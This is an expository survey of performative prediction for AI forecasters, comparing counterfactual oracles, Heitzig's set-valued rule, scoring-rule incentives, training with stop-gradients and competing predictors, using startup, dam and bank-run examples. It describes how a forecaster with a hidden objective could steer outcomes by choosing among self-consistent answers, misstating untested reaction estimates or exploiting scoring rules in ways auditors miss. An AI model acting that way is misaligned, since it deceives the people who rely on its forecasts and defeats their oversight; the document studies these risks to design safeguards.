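Under this score, the forecaster's expected penalty is zero whether it reports honestly or misreports to the fund, because its forecast for the project that the fund backs is correct either way. A forecaster with a hidden objective could therefore still determine which project gets the money by giving a false forecast for the other one, which nobody tests. Misreporting raises the expected penalty only if the fund sometimes backs each project regardless of the forecast. Erasures avoid the scoring problem in a similar way. Ordinary proper scoring rules work for the counterfactual oracle because it is scored only on answers that nobody has acted on.

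### Is it the wrong world?

Heitzig objects that the deletion question's premise is false by the time anyone uses the answer. The founder knew when she asked that she would read the reply. If the outcome depends on what she and her investors believe, the answer "describes the wrong world", because her chance becomes 0.31 once she reads the prediction of 0.4.

A defender can reply that 0.4 is still the true answer to the founder's question, and that an auditor can check it. About 40 per cent of startups whose answers were erased should succeed, so the data would eventually allow an auditor to detect a forecaster who reported 0.6 to serve a hidden objective. An auditor could not use calibration to check a choice between 0.1 and 0.9, because both would be calibrated. This advantage is substantial if the main concern is what a powerful system might do with its freedom to choose. It helps the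 founder less, because she wants to know what will happen now. If she tries to work that out by allowing for her investors' reaction, she finds the same three self-consistent answers and has to choose between them herself.

A warning should often describe what would happen if nobody read it. Holtman points out that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want its predictions to defeat themselves. In the dam example, no forecast is self-consistent because the authority repairs the dam once the published chance of failure reaches 0.5. A counterfactual oracle forecasts 0.8, the authority repairs the dam, and the chance falls to 0.2. The forecast is 0.6 too high once the dam is repaired, but it is exactly the chance of failure if the authority does nothing, which is what the authority needs to know.

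But people may act to prevent a failure even if nobody reads the forecast. Suppose the authority's engineers were already going to inspect the dam and would have found and repaired the fault. The chance of failure if nobody reads the forecast is then 0.2. If the authority reads that figure, decides the dam is safe and cancels the inspection, the chance rises to 0.8. It is safer to warn that the dam has a 0.8 chance of failing without repairs and a 0.2 chance with them, because this remains true whatever the authority had planned.

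The dam's condition doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it, so the authority can learn something from the forecast that was already true, and then act. The founder wants to know, in large part, how confident other people will be in her company, and the forecast itself helps determine that.

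## The view that the predictor should report a set fixed by a rule

The counterfactual oracle gives the founder a probability of 0.4, which stops being right once her investors read it. Heitzig would rather have the oracle answer the founder's actual question, about what happens after people have read the forecast, with a set of probabilities determined by a rule that people fix in advance. One version of the rule gives the founder every probability from 0.1 to 0.4, and another gives every probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The rule is meant to remove the oracle's choice of what to report without trying to remove its influence on the outcome.

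The set is wide because the founder's question doesn't specify which forecast her investors will act on, not because the forecaster is ignorant about the company. The forecaster may know what the startup's chance would be after every possible announcement.

### How investors react to a set

The reaction function must now take sets as inputs. Let f(C) be the startup's chance of success if the forecaster announces the set C. Announcing a set that contains only the number p is the same as announcing p, so f({p}) = g(p). Heitzig reads the empty set as a refusal to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline, 0.4.

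The original curve doesn't determine how investors react to several numbers at once, so the example needs a further assumption. Heitzig supposes that they respond to the midpoint m of the announced range, and that ambiguity unsettles them and pulls the outcome back towards 0.4. The pull grows with the width w of the range:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The range from 0.1 to 0.9, written [0.1, 0.9], has midpoint 0.5 and width 0.8. Announcing it gives 0.52 × 0.417 + 0.48 × 0.4, or about 0.41.

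### A condition that is too weak

A first requirement is that the startup's chance after the announcement should be one of the announced values. In symbols, f(C) must belong to C.

This doesn't single out a set. The set {0.1} meets the requirement because announcing 0.1 makes the startup's chance 0.1, and {0.9} meets it for the same reason. A smallest set would have to lie inside both, and only the empty set does. But the startup's chance can't be in the empty set, so the empty set doesn't meet the requirement. The forecaster still has to choose between 0.1 and 0.9.

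The requirement also doesn't account for how investors use the set. Suppose the forecaster announces [0.3, 0.5] and the chance becomes 0.32, so the report passes. But if investors then settle on 0.3 from that range, the chance falls to 0.22, which is outside the reported set. A report of "between 0 and 1" always passes but gives the founder no information.

### Strong self-consistency

Heitzig replaces the weak requirement with an equation:

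C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }.

A subset C′ of C is a sub-answer, which is what remains after readers narrow the report. C is strongly self-consistent if it meets the equation's two conditions. First, every sub-answer must lead to a probability inside C, so that readers can't make the report wrong by narrowing it. Second, every probability in C must result from some sub-answer, so that the report includes only probabilities that could come about.

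The empty set is a subset of every set, so every strongly self-consistent answer must contain the baseline. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} fail because neither contains the baseline, 0.4.

The second demand rules out reporting every chance that some announcement could produce. Across all possible announcements, the startup's chance ranges from 0.05 to 0.95. But if the forecaster announces [0.05, 0.95], the sub-answers lead only to chances between 0.075 and 0.933, so the values at both ends of the announced range can't occur.

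### Why a smallest answer exists

Sets can be ordered by inclusion, so that a set A counts as smaller than a set B if A lies inside B. Any collection of sets has an intersection, the largest set inside all of them, and a union, the smallest set containing all of them. An ordering in which every collection has two such bounds is called a complete lattice. A function from sets to sets is order-preserving if, whenever A lies inside B, the function's output for A lies inside its output for B. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, every order-preserving function from a complete lattice to itself has a smallest and a largest fixed point.

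Let F(C) be the set of all reactions to the subsets of C. Adding members to C gives it more subsets, so F(C) can only gain members. F is therefore order-preserving, and its fixed points are exactly the strongly self-consistent sets.

The proof that a smallest strongly self-consistent set exists starts with every set C for which F(C) lies inside C. [0, 1] is one such set. Let L be the intersection of them all. L lies inside each C, so F(L) lies inside each F(C) and therefore inside each C, which puts F(L) inside L. Applying F again puts F(F(L)) inside F(L), so F(L) is also one of the sets C, and L must lie inside it. L and F(L) are therefore equal. Every strongly self-consistent set is one of the sets C, so L is the smallest. It isn't empty, because it contains the baseline.

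This approach does not require a continuous reaction, so it also works for the dam. Suppose the authority repairs the dam if any number in the report is 0.5 or more. The chance of failure is 0.8 with no report, 0.2 if the report is 0.8, and 0.8 if the report is 0.2. If the report includes both numbers, the chance is 0.2. The set {0.2, 0.8} is therefore strongly self-consistent, and it is the smallest such set. Although no single number was right for the dam, this set contains the resulting chance of failure however the authority narrows it.

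When a prediction doesn't affect the outcome, F maps every set to the same single number, so that number is the only strongly self-consistent answer. For example, a forecaster asked about an eclipse would report a single probability.

### The startup's least set

The smallest set can be built by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. Each round adds reactions to the numbers found so far. The first round gives {0.40}. This set has two subsets, itself and the empty set, whose reactions are 0.31 and 0.40, so the second round gives {0.31, 0.40}. That set has four subsets, which lead to 0.40, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.23.

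The numbers approach 0.1 without reaching it, so the union of all the rounds does not contain 0.1. Heitzig therefore allows only closed sets, which contain their own limits. If f is continuous, adding the limits to the union gives the smallest closed answer.

Heitzig finds, by calculating on a fine grid, that the least set contains the whole range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and, above that, only isolated points, including 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. It contains the low fixed point, 0.1, but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. The baseline is below the threshold of 0.8, and no report of numbers from 0.1 to 0.4 leads to a chance outside that range, so the search never reaches the optimistic answers.

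Heitzig attributes the broken shape to the ambiguity term, which can make the reaction to a range fall outside the reactions to the individual numbers in it. But with this curve, that happens only for ranges close to 1. For example, announcing [0.95, 1] gives 0.927, while no single number in the range gives less than 0.933. A search that starts from 0.4 never reaches such a range. The gap between 0.31 and 0.40 would remain without the ambiguity term, because 0.40 occurs only when the predictor reports nothing, and any report drawn from the set leads to 0.31 or less.

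Heitzig offers an even-handed variant for readers who want all the self-consistent numbers. It is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every single-number fixed point. For the startup, this is the whole range [0.1, 0.9]. No strongly self-consistent set extends beyond that range, so the even-handed variant is also the largest and least informative of these sets.

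### From the baseline to an equilibrium

A founder can't do much with a filled range and a scatter of points. Heitzig's remedy is to allow only intervals as answers. Intervals also form a complete lattice if, instead of taking the union of several intervals, one takes the smallest interval that covers them. A least answer therefore still exists, and under two conditions it has a simple description:

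- The single-number reaction g is continuous and never falls as the announced probability rises.
- Announcing several numbers never leads to a probability outside the range of the reactions to each number separately.

The least interval then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated updating from the baseline leads to.

Without the ambiguity term, investors respond only to the midpoint of the report, and the startup meets both conditions. Updating from 0.4 leads down to 0.1, so the answer is [0.1, 0.4]. Restoring the term doesn't change the interval here, even though the second condition then fails near 1. The term only pulls reactions towards 0.4, which the interval already contains.

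An exact calculation could take infinitely many steps, so Heitzig also gives a finite version. If the endpoints are limited to two decimal places and the code always rounds outwards, there are only finitely many intervals. A search that only widens its answer must therefore stop. For the startup, again without the ambiguity term, the lower end moves through 0.40, 0.30, 0.22, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.11 to 0.10 and stays there. Outward rounding can make the answer slightly too wide but never too narrow. A similar method works for forecasts of several quantities, using many-sided shapes instead of intervals.

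### What is left to choose

Heitzig calls a rule agency-neutral if it leaves the system nothing to choose, and value-symmetric if it treats an event and its opposite alike. The least set has both properties, but it can leave out self-consistent numbers, so it may not be even-handed.

With value symmetry, coherence tests no longer wrongly find an inconsistency when the founders of two identical companies ask opposite questions. Under the interval rule, the predictor gives [0.1, 0.4] to the founder who asks about the probability of success and [0.6, 0.9] to the one who asks about failure. These are the same forecast, since the probability of failure is one minus the probability of success.

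But a rule that reports a single number can also be agency-neutral and value-symmetric. One such rule is to update from the baseline and announce the end point, 0.1. When its conditions hold, the interval rule uses the same calculation but reports both the starting point and the end point. Heitzig objects that reporting only one of the three numbers would decide the founder's future "on grounds the question never supplied".

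The set decides a good deal too. The table uses the reaction function with the ambiguity term.

| Rule | Report to the founder | Chance of success after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Update from the baseline, announce the end point | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Least closed set | 0.10 to 0.26, with isolated points up to 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Least interval | [0.1, 0.4] | 0.22 |
| Even-handed set | [0.1, 0.9] | 0.41 |

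The designer has to decide whether answers may be any closed sets or only intervals, and whether to report the least set or the even-handed one. In the startup example, the first choice changes only the wording of the report, because investors respond to its lowest and highest numbers. The second changes the startup's chance by about 19 percentage points. Heitzig calls the second choice "a real modelling decision" and leaves open which variant should be the standard answer. The defence is that a person, not the system, makes this decision, once and in advance. That is a fair reply to the worry about hidden objectives. Bengio and colleagues defend audited selection criteria the same way, but Heitzig's rule leaves less to specify because nobody has to define harm.

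The answer is unique only if silence counts as a sub-answer. If the equation covered only sub-answers with at least one number in them, {0.1}, {0.8} and {0.9} would each be strongly self-consistent, and they would tie again. The reason for including silence is not obvious, since investors who have read a report can narrow it down but can't go back to never having received one. Heitzig faults the counterfactual oracle for describing the wrong world, yet the set rule puts that oracle's answer, 0.4, into every report. A public refusal to answer may also differ from never having been asked, because investors could take it as a bad sign.

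The baseline, which is the chance without a forecast, also determines which fixed point the least interval reaches. Without the ambiguity term, a startup with a baseline of 0.79 gets [0.1, 0.79], and its chance after the report is about 0.35. A startup with a baseline of 0.81 gets [0.81, 0.9], and its chance is about 0.86. A difference of two percentage points in the baseline therefore becomes a difference of about 50 points after the report. Heitzig accepts this because a person who starts from the baseline and keeps asking until the answer stops changing will never reach the fixed points on the other side of the threshold.

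Extending the interval to the nearest stable fixed point would move the jump but not remove it, and the report could then be wrong. With a baseline of 0.7, the nearest stable fixed point is 0.9, but investors who read [0.7, 0.9] and settle on 0.7 bring about a chance of 0.67, which is outside the interval. This is a good argument against extending the interval this way, but a weaker one for leaving out 0.9 altogether, because the founder's investors read one report and don't go through a series of updates. If the forecaster announced 0.9 at the start, it would be correct.

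An investor who needs at least a 0.3 chance of success can't tell from a forecast of [0.1, 0.4] whether to invest. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) describe the general problem in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. A reader can clearly prefer one action to another only if it is at least as good under every probability in the set, and often neither action is. The reader then needs a further rule, such as averaging the probabilities or preparing for the worst. Investors who average the ends of [0.1, 0.4] get 0.25 and don't invest, while those who go by the best case use 0.4 and invest.

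If the forecaster gives the even-handed answer, [0.1, 0.9], the outcome can depend entirely on the rule readers use to act on it. If the investors all prepare for the worst case, the startup has a 10 per cent chance, and if they all go by the best case, it has a 90 per cent chance. Strong self-consistency allows this because both results lie inside the reported set. The investors, rather than the forecaster, then choose between the fixed points, which is an improvement for someone worried about what a powerful predictor might do with that choice. But this doesn't help the founder plan, and her investors have to coordinate. Strong self-consistency assumes that all readers narrow the report in the same way. If half of them settle on 0.1 and half on 0.9, it doesn't guarantee that the result lies inside the reported set.

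Announcing [0.1, 0.9] can still influence the founder's chance of success. In the example, her chance ends up at 0.41, close to what it would have been with no report, but only because the ambiguity term is defined to pull it towards the baseline. Real investors might dislike ambiguity and treat a wide range as bad news. However they respond, the report is hard to prove wrong, because among 1,000 such startups it would be correct if anywhere from 100 to 900 succeeded.

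The rule can also make a report less precise when there is only one fixed point, and so no choice for the rule to remove. In the election with g(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.6. Suppose the candidate's chance without a forecast is 0.75, and voters respond to the midpoint of whatever range they read. The least interval is then [0.525, 0.75], because announcing 0.75 leads to 0.525. A company that would earn 6 without a forecast, and whose only correct forecast is 10.5, gets the range from 6 to 10.5. A designer could report sets only for questions with several fixed points and give a single number otherwise. But on the founder's curve, an error of half a percentage point between 0.8 and 0.9 is enough to hide two of the three fixed points, so the code might wrongly treat the question as having only one.

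### An honest estimate of every reaction

These results all assume f is known. A trained network would have to estimate f, and a network with a hidden objective could change the report by misstating it.

The size of the misstatement the network would need depends on the variant. If answers must be intervals, the same half-point error, accidental or deliberate, would shrink the even-handed answer from [0.1, 0.9] to [0.1, 0.4]. It would not affect the least interval, which depends only on reactions to reports between 0.1 and 0.4. To move the least interval to the optimistic end by misstating the baseline alone, the network would have to report more than 0.8 instead of 0.4. The least set is therefore much harder to manipulate than the even-handed one for this startup, but not for one with a baseline of 0.79.

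Reporting sets also requires the network to supply many more estimates. With endpoints to two decimal places there are 5,151 possible intervals, and the startup's outcome tests only the estimate for the interval that the forecaster announces. When the interval theorem applies, the code needs only a handful of reactions to single numbers, but someone still has to check that announcing an interval never produces a reaction outside those that the numbers in it would produce. The problem of checking untested estimates arises for every proposal that searches for fixed points.

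Heitzig does address a different difficulty, which is how to train a forecaster to report sets truthfully. Singh and colleagues recount several impossibility theorems showing that scoring rules can't in general make truthful reporting of a set the forecaster's uniquely best strategy. They avoid this problem by having the reader announce a probability distribution over ways of resolving the ambiguity, then scoring the forecaster using one drawn at random. In Heitzig's design, the network never reports a set. It gives an ordinary probability for each hypothetical report, and separate code assembles the set. Developers score the network with an ordinary scoring rule, using the outcome that follows the report actually made. As in Scientist AI, training must not adjust the network according to which answer the code finds.

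This division of labour matches the one between the Predictor and the Scaffold, and Heitzig offers the set rule as a replacement for the Scaffold's tie-breaking criteria. The Scaffold that Bengio and colleagues define releases a single number or nothing. To adopt the rule, they would have to train the Predictor on questions of the form do(answer = C) and let the Scaffold release sets.

Heitzig also suggests using sets in the Guardrail, which could evaluate an answer by the highest probability of harm in the set. If the designers count the startup's failure as the harm, the report [0.1, 0.4] implies a chance of failure of up to 0.9. Compared with silence, that raises the log-odds of failure by 1.8, so a Guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the report. The report actually leads to a 0.78 chance of failure, which raises the log-odds by only 0.84, so the ordinary Guardrail would allow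 it.

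## The view that scoring and training decide which answer is reported

Heitzig's set rule works only if a trained network estimates readers' reactions honestly, which depends on what its training rewards. Some researchers who study scoring rules and machine learning hold that the way developers score and train a forecaster determines which answer it reports, so developers can change the answer by changing the incentives.

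A forecaster that maximises its expected score under squared error would tell the startup's founder that either success or failure is certain. A forecaster that learns by repeated retraining would give her a probability of success of 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where its training began.

### When an honest forecast doesn't score best

A scoring rule turns an announced probability and the actual outcome into a score. Suppose an event has probability q whatever the forecaster announces. The rule is proper if no announcement has a higher expected score than q, and strictly proper if every other announcement has a lower one. Squared error, or the Brier score, is strictly proper if lower error counts as a better score. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

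On a performative question, the expected squared error of announcing p is

(p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)).

The first term is the squared residual. The second is the event's unpredictability, which a forecaster can reduce by pushing the event's probability towards 0 or 1.

| Announced probability p | Resulting probability g(p) | Squared residual | Unpredictability | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
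| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.007 | 0.243 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

The best announcement is that the startup will certainly fail, which is not one of the three fixed points. It discourages investors even more than a forecast of 0.1 does, lowering the startup's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.05. The gain from a more predictable outcome outweighs the penalty for being wrong by five percentage points.

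An auditor can detect a forecaster that maximises its score, because calibration and coherence tests can both reveal its residual of 0.05, whereas choosing between 0.1 and 0.9 leaves no such evidence.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some reaction function has that probability as its only fixed point, but a different announcement scores higher. The slope of this reaction function stays below 1, so the rule can reward dishonesty even when readers respond mildly.

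Let H(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who announces p when the event's probability is p. Under a strictly proper rule, H is strictly convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards, so from any point inside the range it rises in at least one direction. If readers made every forecast come true exactly, the forecaster could score higher by announcing another probability in that direction. If the reaction is very slightly weaker, so that only the original probability is still a fixed point, that other forecast becomes a little inaccurate, but it still scores higher as long as the change is small enough.

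A score-maximising forecaster may therefore report dishonestly even when there is only one fixed point, as with the coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast.

### How large the error can be

When the best-scoring announcement lies strictly between 0 and 1, setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives

p − g(p) = g′(p) × H′(p) / H″(p).

Here g′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, H′(p) is the slope of H, and H″(p) is the rate at which that slope changes. For squared error, the last fraction is p − 1/2. The forecaster therefore pushes its forecast away from one half when forecasts are self-fulfilling, and towards one half when they are self-defeating. In the election with g(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the best-scoring announcement is 0.575, not the fixed point 0.6. The lower forecast brings out a few more supporters and raises the candidate's chance to about 0.61.

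The residual is zero only if g′(p) or H′(p) is zero at the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this has probability zero for a smooth reaction function drawn at random from a broad class.

The formula also implies that if the slope of g never exceeds L in absolute value, the residual is at most L/2 under squared error and at most about 0.22L under the logarithmic score. If L is below 1, the distance from the fixed point is at most the corresponding limit divided by 1 − L.

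To see how large the errors usually are, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes, and calculated the announcement with the best expected squared error for each. In the 948 runs that finished within two minutes, the distance between the announced and resulting lists of probabilities averaged 0.100, which is about what moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another would produce. The announced probabilities were on average 0.152 from the fixed point. These figures describe an ideal score-maximiser and invented readers, so they show that the incentive can be substantial but don't measure how far a trained network would follow it.

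### Scores that favour one outcome

In the startup example, squared error leaves the forecaster indifferent between success and failure, because announcing 0 and announcing 1 both give an error of 0.05. This tie depends on the particular curve and scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, another standard rule, the forecaster prefers success. A wrong announcement of certainty receives an infinite penalty, so the forecaster avoids announcing exactly 0 or 1. The best announcement is about 0.975, which gives the startup a 0.94 chance of success. The best pessimistic announcement, about 0.02, scores slightly worse.

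Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run is

g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.1 and 0.9 again have the same expected squared error. A system that maximises its score can also announce probabilities that aren't fixed points. If it announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run becomes 0.946 and the expected error is 0.054. The best reassuring announcement, about 0.03, has an expected error of 0.078. The system would therefore announce the run and probably cause it, even though nobody gave it a goal about banks.

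The incentive can also do harm when no fixed point exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. The best-scoring forecast is 70 per cent, the highest number that doesn't trigger extra care. Its expected squared error is 0.13, while any higher forecast has an expected squared error of at least 0.41. The forecaster therefore scores best by leaving these patients without extra care. The Scaffold's fallback of publishing the number with the smallest residual would also select 70 per cent.

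### A remedy for yes-or-no questions

The residual depends on H′(p)/H″(p), so a designer can shrink it by choosing a rule for which this fraction is small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose H is proportional to e^(Kp). The fraction is then 1/K, and the residual is at most L/K. With a large enough K, the best-scoring announcement is as close to honest as the designer likes.

This guarantee requires a huge difference in stakes. The startup's reaction function has a maximum slope of about 1.33, so guaranteeing a residual of at most 0.01 requires a K of about 133. At that K, the penalty for a small misreport is about 10⁴⁶ times larger when the true probability is 0.9 than when it is 0.1. A network trained on this score would learn almost nothing about low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has the same defect, because the ratio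 between the largest and smallest stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

The remedy also makes the forecaster favor higher fixed points, which score better because H rises with p. For the startup, it would announce about 0.92, slightly above the highest fixed point. If the stakes rose with the probability of failure instead, it would announce about 0.09. Both rules are proper and give the same guarantee of accuracy, so a designer might choose between them without thinking about the founder, but the choice would still determine whether her company is likely to survive.

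For questions with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule gives such a guarantee for every reaction function with a given maximum slope. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when the slope is small, the smallest error a designer can guarantee grows at least in proportion to it. If the founder asked whether her company would fail, survive or flourish, changing the scoring rule could reduce the incentive to misreport but not, in general, remove it.

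### Leaving the effect out of the training signal

Developers usually train a network by gradient descent, which changes it repeatedly in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces its error. On a performative question, the direction depends on whether the calculation includes the forecast's effect on the world. The slope of the full expected squared error is

2(p − g(p)) + g′(p)(1 − 2p).

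The second part rewards the forecaster for making the event more predictable. A stop-gradient removes it by treating g(p) as a fixed number when calculating the step, which leaves 2(p − g(p)). That expression is zero only at a fixed point, so training can settle inside the range only on a self-consistent forecast.

Ordinary training on recorded outcomes has the same effect. The developers publish a forecast, record 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and move the forecast towards that number. The calculation doesn't account for the forecast's influence on the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson, who co-wrote the paper on scoring rules, analysed several such procedures and found that they lead to fixed points under suitable conditions.

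They also point out that other common training methods bring the effect back. A policy-gradient method tries different announcements and makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. Q-learning estimates the expected score of each announcement and picks the one with the highest estimate. Both methods compare what happens after different announcements, so on the founder's question either could lead the predictor to announce certainty, which scores better than 0.1 or 0.9.

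The table shows which forecast each of four methods reaches for the startup from three starting forecasts, assuming squared error and enough data to estimate each step accurately.

| Training method | Start at 0.4 | Start at 0.7 | Start at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Small steps with a stop-gradient | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Small steps on the full expected error | 0 | 1 | 1 |
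| Trying every announcement and keeping the best | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

A forecaster that starts at 0.7 ends at 0.1 with a stop-gradient and at 1 without it. The founder's chance of success is 10 per cent in the first case and 95 per cent in the second. Accuracy and good outcomes are separate aims, and here the honest method, which uses the stop-gradient, is much worse for her.

Stop-gradients control only what training rewards. Hudson notes that a network might still learn to search internally for high-scoring answers. Hubinger and colleagues observed that training on historical data also doesn't determine how the network will treat its own influence on outcomes.

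A prediction market can also separate accuracy from influence. A trader with a small share of the money can barely move the price, so they profit by correcting a wrong price, not by moving the price to change the event. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if every trader is this small, the market's equilibrium price is close to a fixed point. A large trader who already holds contracts on the event would have a reason to push the price.

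### The basin where training began

A basin is the set of starting forecasts from which a procedure reaches the same end point. For the startup, retraining has two basins, which meet at the threshold of 0.8.

Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than maximising the score, because the procedure doesn't select the fixed point to achieve any goal. The fixed point it reaches depends on incidental facts such as the starting forecast. This is a good answer to the worry that training rewards steering, but the procedure is still more likely to reach some fixed points than others. If developers drew the starting forecast at random between 0 and 1, retraining would end at 0.1 four times out of five. In practice they would probably start by training on past startups for which nobody published a forecast. The network would then begin near the baseline of 0.4, and retraining would lower all of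 its forecasts for companies like the founder's to 0.1.

Developers could start training at 0.85 instead and get 0.9. The starting forecast then determines which answer is reported, and an auditor who looks only at the scoring rule and the final network won't see this. People also need a record of the starting forecast to know why a forecaster is pessimistic.

Small steps can converge where full retraining does not. Suppose the chance that the dam fails falls in a straight line from 0.8 to 0.2 as the published forecast rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A forecaster who retrains fully from 0.3 jumps to 0.8, then to 0.2, then back to 0.8, and never settles. If each round instead moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards the latest result, it settles at 0.5, the only fixed point. Under Treutlein and Hudson's conditions, full retraining converges locally if the slope of g at the fixed point is between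 −1 and 1, whereas small enough gradient steps need only a slope below 1.

### How easily developers can find a stable answer

A halving search like the one for the Scaffold easily finds a fixed point for one yes-or-no question with a continuous reaction. Finding one is harder when many forecasts affect one another. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) measure the strength of the feedback by a number ρ, which combines how strongly the model shifts the data with the shape of the error function. For forecasts scored by squared error, ρ is essentially the largest slope of the reaction.

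Repeated retraining converges quickly when ρ is well below 1. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with many strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and no efficient method for finding one in such games is known. The result holds even for squared error and linear reactions. They also proved that, in the worst case, any method that learns about the feedback only by retraining needs a number of retraining steps that grows exponentially with the number of model parameters.

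The randomised forecasts that Perdomo studied are much easier to find. His procedure works in rounds:

1. For each number it could announce, the forecaster adds up its past errors, giving more weight to similar cases with similar forecasts.
2. If past forecasts near 0.3 were too low and those near 0.6 were too high, it searches between them for the number at which the weighted errors cancel, and announces it.
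3. After n rounds, it has n forecasting rules. For each new case, it picks one of them at random.

The remaining calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Perdomo also proves that the forecasts are stable under squared error, meaning that no other rule from a chosen class would have predicted the resulting outcomes better. The proof doesn't establish which stable forecasts the procedure will find. For the startup, always announcing 0.1 and always announcing 0.9 both meet the guarantee.

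*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the approach to models in general. It shows that developers can get a stable mixture by running any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, and then choosing at random among the successive models it produces. This takes many deployments, but a large platform may be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduced the number to roughly d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is the permitted error. Their method requires no assumption about how predictions affect the data.

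These results are compatible with the hardness proof because a stable mixture is easier to achieve than a stable model. Farina and Perdomo show that when ρ is at most 1, developers can get a single stable model by averaging the models in a suitable mixture. Averaging fails under stronger feedback, as in the startup example. A mixture that predicts 0.1 half the time and 0.9 half the time is stable, but its average, 0.5, is not a fixed point.

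The basic definition of a stable mixture is also a weak test of honesty. A mixture passes if no single model would have had a lower error on the pooled outcomes. Suppose a forecaster announces 0 to half of the founders and 1 to the rest, and has an error of 0.05. Half of all the startups then succeed, so any single forecast for all of them would have had an error of at least 0.25 on the same outcomes. The mixture therefore passes, even though each of its forecasts is off by five percentage points.

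### When developers select among trained models

Even if each training step ignores the forecast's effect on the world, choosing among the trained models can reward that effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in simple simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use "hidden incentive" to mean an available way of improving performance that the learning algorithm doesn't exploit, not a secret preference in the model.

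In the first test, a learner predicts two random quantities that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them increases the error in the current round but reduces it in the next, because it removes the randomness from the other quantity. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, learners often made the distorted prediction. The error function was the same as before, and the selection step alone rewarded learners for influencing future data.

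The second test was a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should always have defected. With population-based training, it often cooperated. With Q-learning, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, even without selection among learners. Because the learner usually repeated its previous move, it tended to cooperate in rounds where the reward was already good, and the algorithm attributed that reward to cooperating.

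Rotating the learners among copies of the environment largely fixed the problem in both tests. A learner that made the next round easier then passed the benefit to a rival, so selection no longer favoured doing so. The fix was incomplete for small populations with very frequent selection, where cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some cases.

A third simulation modelled a news service whose recommendations change what users like and which users stay. In 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60 per cent, and weaker learners changed their users less than ordinary training did. Rotating the learners didn't work well in this simulation. The results show that adding selection can increase the change in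 users without changing the stated objective. They don't show how much real recommenders change their users, because the researchers built the feedback into the simulation.

The same could happen with the founder's forecaster. Suppose developers train several versions with a stop-gradient, and small errors leave one announcing 0.95 and another 0.9. On startups that read the forecasts, the first has an expected squared error of 0.063 and the second has 0.09. Developers who keep the version with the lowest error would keep the exaggerated one, and repeating this would push the forecasts towards certainty. Bengio and colleagues' training rules forbid this kind of selection.

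### Making predictors compete

Hudson's remedy is to score two or more predictors against each other. Each predictor forecasts what would happen under every action a decision-maker could take, and its score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. The scores therefore add up to zero. Steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable action helps every predictor equally, so none gains an advantage.

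In the example of the fund choosing between two projects with success chances of 0.5 and 0.25, a single forecaster could lower its expected error by reporting 0.2 for the better project. Suppose instead that there are two forecasters, and the fund uses the higher forecast for each project. If one reports 0.2 for the better project and the other honestly reports 0.5, the fund still backs that project. The misreporter's expected squared error is 0.34 and its rival's is 0.25, so it loses by 0.09. If both report 0.2, the fund backs the worse project and they tie, but either could gain 0.09 by reporting 0.5 instead.

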